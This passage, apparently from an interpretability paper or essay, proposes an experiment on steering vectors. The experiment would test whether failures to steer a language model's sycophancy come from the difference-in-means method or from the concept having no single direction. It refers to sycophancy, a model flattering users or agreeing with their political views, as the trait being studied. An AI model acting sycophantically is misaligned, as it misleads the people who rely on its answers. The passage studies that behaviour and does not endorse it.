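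To decide between the two readings for a trait such as sycophancy, researchers could train vectors at several layers and test each one on new questions in a new format. If one vector shifted the model's answers the right way on nearly all of the questions, including those where the difference in means had failed, the earlier failures would be due to the difference-in-means method. If every vector still failed on many questions, but a shift that depended on the input succeeded, it would be more likely that the concept has no single direction. The evidence for this would be stronger if the questions fell into groups, such as flattery and political agreement, and a different vector worked reliably in each. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Braun ran this experiment on the traits that were hardest to steer.
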